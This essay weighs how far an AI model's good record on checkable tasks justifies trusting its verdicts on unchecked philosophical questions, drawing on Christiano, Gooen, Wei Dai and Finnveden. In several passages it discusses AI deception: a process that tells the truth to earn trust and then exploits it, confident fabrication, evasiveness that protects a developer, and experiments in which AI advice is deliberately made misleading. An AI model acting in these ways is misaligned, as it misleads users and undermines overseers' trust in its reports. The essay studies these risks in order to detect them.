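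RLVR could also interfere by teaching models to sound certain about unsettled questions, which *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* suggests is a further effect of rewarding guesses. As evidence of confident guessing, the essay cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. It also says that nobody seems to have measured the effect on unsettled questions.

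Defenders of the third premise can reply that researchers can detect many kinds of interference without knowing the right answer. For instance, they could ask a model to explain the error that makes the Riemann hypothesis false. Nobody has proved or disproved this conjecture, so a model that confidently describes an error is making one up. Such tests find only the kinds of interference that researchers think to look for.

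### What a correlation implies

The second premise is often a matter of degree, and a correlation roughly indicates how much a difference in degree matters. Suppose a model is two standard deviations above average in mathematics, and we want to predict its standing in another domain. If scores follow bell curves and the correlation between the domains is r, the model's expected standing in the other domain is 2r standard deviations above average, and the uncertainty around that estimate has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

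Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation for illustration, a model two standard deviations above average on one benchmark has an expected standing of 2 × 0.68 = 1.36 standard deviations above average on the other. The standard deviation around that estimate is √(1 − 0.68²) = 0.73, so the 95% range is 1.36 ± 1.96 × 0.73, or about −0.1 to 2.8. The table compares this with a correlation of 0.3.

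| Correlation | Expected standing | 95% range | Chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 1.36 | −0.1 to 2.8 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −1.3 to 2.5 | 74% |

With the higher correlation, the user can be fairly confident that the model is better than average in the second domain, but with the lower correlation, the model could easily be among the worse ones there.

We don't know which correlation applies to conceptual questions. The figure of 0.68 comes from benchmarks with answer keys, and without an answer key nobody can calculate how often models reach the right verdict. The prediction also assumes that the model is typical of those in the sample. If its developer raised its mathematics score with extra drills, as firm A did in the earlier example, its standing in other domains will probably be lower than predicted.

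A high standing does not make a model reliable, because it only compares the model with other models. Suppose the average model judges 55% of ethical arguments correctly, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A model 1.36 standard deviations above average would then be right 55 + 1.36 × 4 = 60.4% of the time. If it is equally accurate on sound and unsound arguments, each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.604 / 0.396, or about 1.5. A user who thought the argument about future generations had a 50% chance of being sound should lower that to about 40% if the model judges it unsound. Even a model at the top of the range, 2.8 standard deviations above average, would be right only 66% of the time.

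The same lead over the average model would justify a much larger update in a domain where models are generally good. If the average model were right 80% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a model 1.36 standard deviations above average would be right 86.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 6.6, and the user's probability would fall to 0.13.

### Ramanujan's intuitions

People have faced the question of how far to trust an excellent record before. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for giving answers with no apparent derivation. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a question posted on an online forum, quotes a story about a puzzle he was given. A street has houses numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a formula that solved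 every puzzle of this type, and said the answer had simply come to his mind.

Anyone can check the answer to the original puzzle, house 204 on a street of 288, by confirming that the house numbers on each side add up to 20,706. Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers a harder case, in which we trust Ramanujan's intuitions because proofs keep confirming them, but they also suggest claims that nobody can verify. Christiano thinks we can still apply Bayes' rule. If "this process produces true statements" started out more plausible than "this process produces true statements only when I can check them", it remains more plausible after a string of successes.

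Correct answers on checkable claims do not help us decide whether a process is always right or right only on checkable claims, because both hypotheses predict them. Suppose someone starts out 3% confident in the first hypothesis, 1% confident in the second, and 96% confident that the process guesses whether each claim is true. Twenty correct answers practically rule out guessing, since a guesser would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. The other two hypotheses now have probabilities of 75% and 25%, and a thousand more correct answers would not change them. If the process guesses on uncheckable claims under the second hypothesis, the expected accuracy on those claims is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% = 87.5%.

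That is a good reason to trust the process, but it depends entirely on the starting odds of 3 to 1. In a discussion of the case, one reader worried that the less favourable hypothesis could keep a probability of almost 50%, which would be dangerous for anyone who has to rely on many such judgments. If each of ten unrelated processes has a 25% risk of sometimes being wrong, the chance that all ten are always right is less than 6%. Christiano questioned the 50% figure and replied that being right only on checkable claims is probably not catastrophic by itself. He was more concerned about a process that tells the truth to earn people's trust, building a record that looks perfect until it exploits that trust.

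### What a universal reasoner would owe us

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* describes a reasoner that could handle such cases. Let A be a system that answers questions, and let C be some other computation, such as a trained model. A "epistemically dominates" C from a particular person's point of view if

E[X | Φ] = E[A's estimate of X | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what A and C believe. E is the person's own expectation. Suppose the person learns that A gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and C gives it 0.2. They should then adopt 0.7, because they expect A to have already taken into account anything useful that C knows. A type of reasoner is universal if, for every C, a version of it with only slightly more computing power than C dominates C.

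A universal reasoner may use Ramanujan's intuitions "because it works" when it predicts the kind of claim that proofs have confirmed. If the intuitions also reflect facts that the record cannot confirm, the reasoner has to find out what those facts are and whether they give a reason to distrust the intuitions. It does not need to understand every step of the process that produces them.

One of Christiano's examples shows how difficult this could be. A program forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers, and people only ever check the one number that gives the forecast. The rest may describe many other things about the world. To dominate this program, a universal reasoner would have to work out what those numbers refer to and whether they are accurate. Christiano hopes it would find a simple explanation for both the table's structure and the program's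 success, namely that the numbers describe the real world. He calls this part of his discussion speculative.

A universal reasoner would have to show the user the basis for the model's verdict on the argument about future generations. The model might have detected a real flaw in the premise about unborn people, or it might be repeating an opinion common in its training text. The user can't tell which from a good record in mathematics.

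A universal reasoner may not be possible. One candidate is HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question by dividing it into smaller ones and giving those to copies of themselves, who do the same. According to the forum post about Ramanujan, step-by-step reasoning can verify his theorems but may not be able to reproduce the intuitions that led to them. A commenter added that working out how an opaque program succeeds might take far more effort than running it. Users therefore cannot count on help from a universal reasoner and have to rely on more limited evidence.

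### How much poor feedback matters

People who work on this problem disagree about how good that evidence can be. Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, thinks developers could build trustworthy systems for high-level strategic questions, such as which companies would benefit most from firing their chief executives. He argues that AI can improve without perfect verification, as it already has in coding. Models now write simpler, better-documented and more maintainable code, even though these qualities are harder to check than whether a program runs.

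Gooen suggests testing such systems on forecasts, strategy games like Civilization 5, and how well they predict what particular experts would conclude after careful thought. Weaker checks include comparing answers from models of different sizes and demanding detailed justifications for surprising claims. He points out that human intellectuals are just as hard to verify, and that people should be equally suspicious of most of them.

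The comparison with people is fair, but it supports lowering our trust in pundits as much as raising our trust in AI. The coding example is also weaker than it looks. Maintainable code usually has to work, and models get plenty of feedback on whether code works, but ethics has no closely related quality that is as easy to check.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, is much less optimistic. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. He has argued that AI systems learn from data much less efficiently than people do, and that developers compensate by supplying far more of it. This works in games, mathematics and coding, but philosophy and long-term strategy don't have enough data or feedback.

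He describes a problem much like the user's. He cannot give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field, ask whether the paper's conclusions are reasonable, and trust the answer. He thinks any improvement in this has been too small to notice, if there has been any at all. The rise in LMCA scores is evidence against his view, though rating a short critique is easier than assessing a whole paper.

Wei Dai also worries that partial progress could be harmful. Almost nobody trusts AI with philosophy while it is obviously bad at it, but slightly better systems might win people's trust too early. An AI that was persuasive but bad at philosophy could then set the subject back. This risk is a good reason to measure reliability and persuasiveness separately, but it doesn't suggest that reliability can't improve.

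Lukas Finnveden's Forethought essay proposes experiments that could help settle the disagreement. Forecasts about tomorrow's news provide a huge amount of feedback, forecasts one to 12 months ahead provide less, and longer-range forecasts provide almost none in time to be useful. Finnveden would use the medium-range questions as a "lab" to find out which kinds of reasoning and ways of working with AI lead people to the truth, then apply the lessons to longer-range questions.

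He wants those lessons to be ones people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. People can judge whether a lesson like that should carry over to a new subject, but they could not judge this for an unexplained 100,000-word prompt that happens to give good forecasts. He also suggests having a team deliberately make AI advice subtly misleading. If people then make terrible forecasts without noticing, we should assume that a deceptive AI could also mislead them on long-range questions. These experiments would test whether reliability on checked questions carries over to unchecked ones more directly than another mathematics benchmark would, although the jump from one-year forecasts to ethics is bigger than the jump from one-year to ten-year forecasts.

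### Substitutes for checking

Several methods provide some evidence about unchecked questions, and each mainly helps to support one of the three premises.

| Method | What it helps to support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed outcomes | Reliability on checked questions | Many questions never resolve |
| Hidden-answer tests | The same ability at work | Answers leak to the model |
| Consistency checks | No interference | Models can be consistently wrong |
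| Graded arguments | The same ability at work | Graders can share a mistake |
| Independently trained models | No interference | Models learn from the same text |

Some questions that can't be checked now can be checked once their outcomes are known, and the model cannot have seen the answers in advance. But the delay makes comparisons harder. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that newer models on ForecastBench have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered. Gooen suggests extending the method by having the most trusted AI of ten years from now grade today's strategic advice. That might work well for advice whose results are visible by then. For philosophy, people would first have to decide whether to trust the future AI's judgment on questions they still couldn't check.

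In a hidden-answer test, the researchers know the answer and the model does not. Finnveden suggests "past-casting", in which researchers train a model only on old text and ask it about later events. Ideally, some models would have seen nothing from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. Such a model could judge a dispute that specialists settled only after its training text ends, such as whether people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture. If it did well without any training on disputes of that kind, that would be good evidence that its ability carries over to questions it was not trained on. However, websites often update old articles, which can reveal later events to the model. The method also works only for questions that eventually get an answer, and a model might do worse on those that never do.

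Consistency checks can prove that a model is making mistakes without showing which answers are mistaken. Suppose researchers reword an argument in ten ways that do not affect its soundness, and a model calls it sound six times and unsound four times. At least four of its answers must be wrong. As with ACCoRD, though, a consistent model can still be wrong. Finnveden suggests a version that looks for interference by comparing a model's answers to questions that differ only in their implications for a topic on which the model might try to mislead people. If the model becomes evasive only when an answer would embarrass its developer, something other than reasoning is affecting its answers.

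Grading arguments, as in LMCA, is the only method here that directly measures reasoning on conceptual questions. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* recommends having trained philosophers grade the reasoning more than the verdict, including whether a model noticed a trap in the question and kept track of its uncertainty. The essay warns against training models to please an AI judge, because the models would move towards whatever the judge already believed. Human graders have a related limitation. Speakers in a Forethought podcast episode discussed whether people could recognise superhuman philosophy at all, since it is hard to evaluate work beyond one's own level.

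Agreement between independently trained models helps to rule out interference from any single developer. Finnveden imagines groups with different political affiliations each training their own truth-seeking AI and finding that the systems tend to converge. Suppose five models all judge the argument about future generations to be unsound. If each verdict had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the models' errors were independent, their agreement would have a ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and would lower the user's probability that the argument is sound from 0.5 to 0.12. But if all five had picked up the same view from the same books, the ratio would still be 1.5 and the probability would be 0.40. The models might also agree because every developer had trained them not to give answers that people find weird, and the right answer in philosophy might be a weird one.
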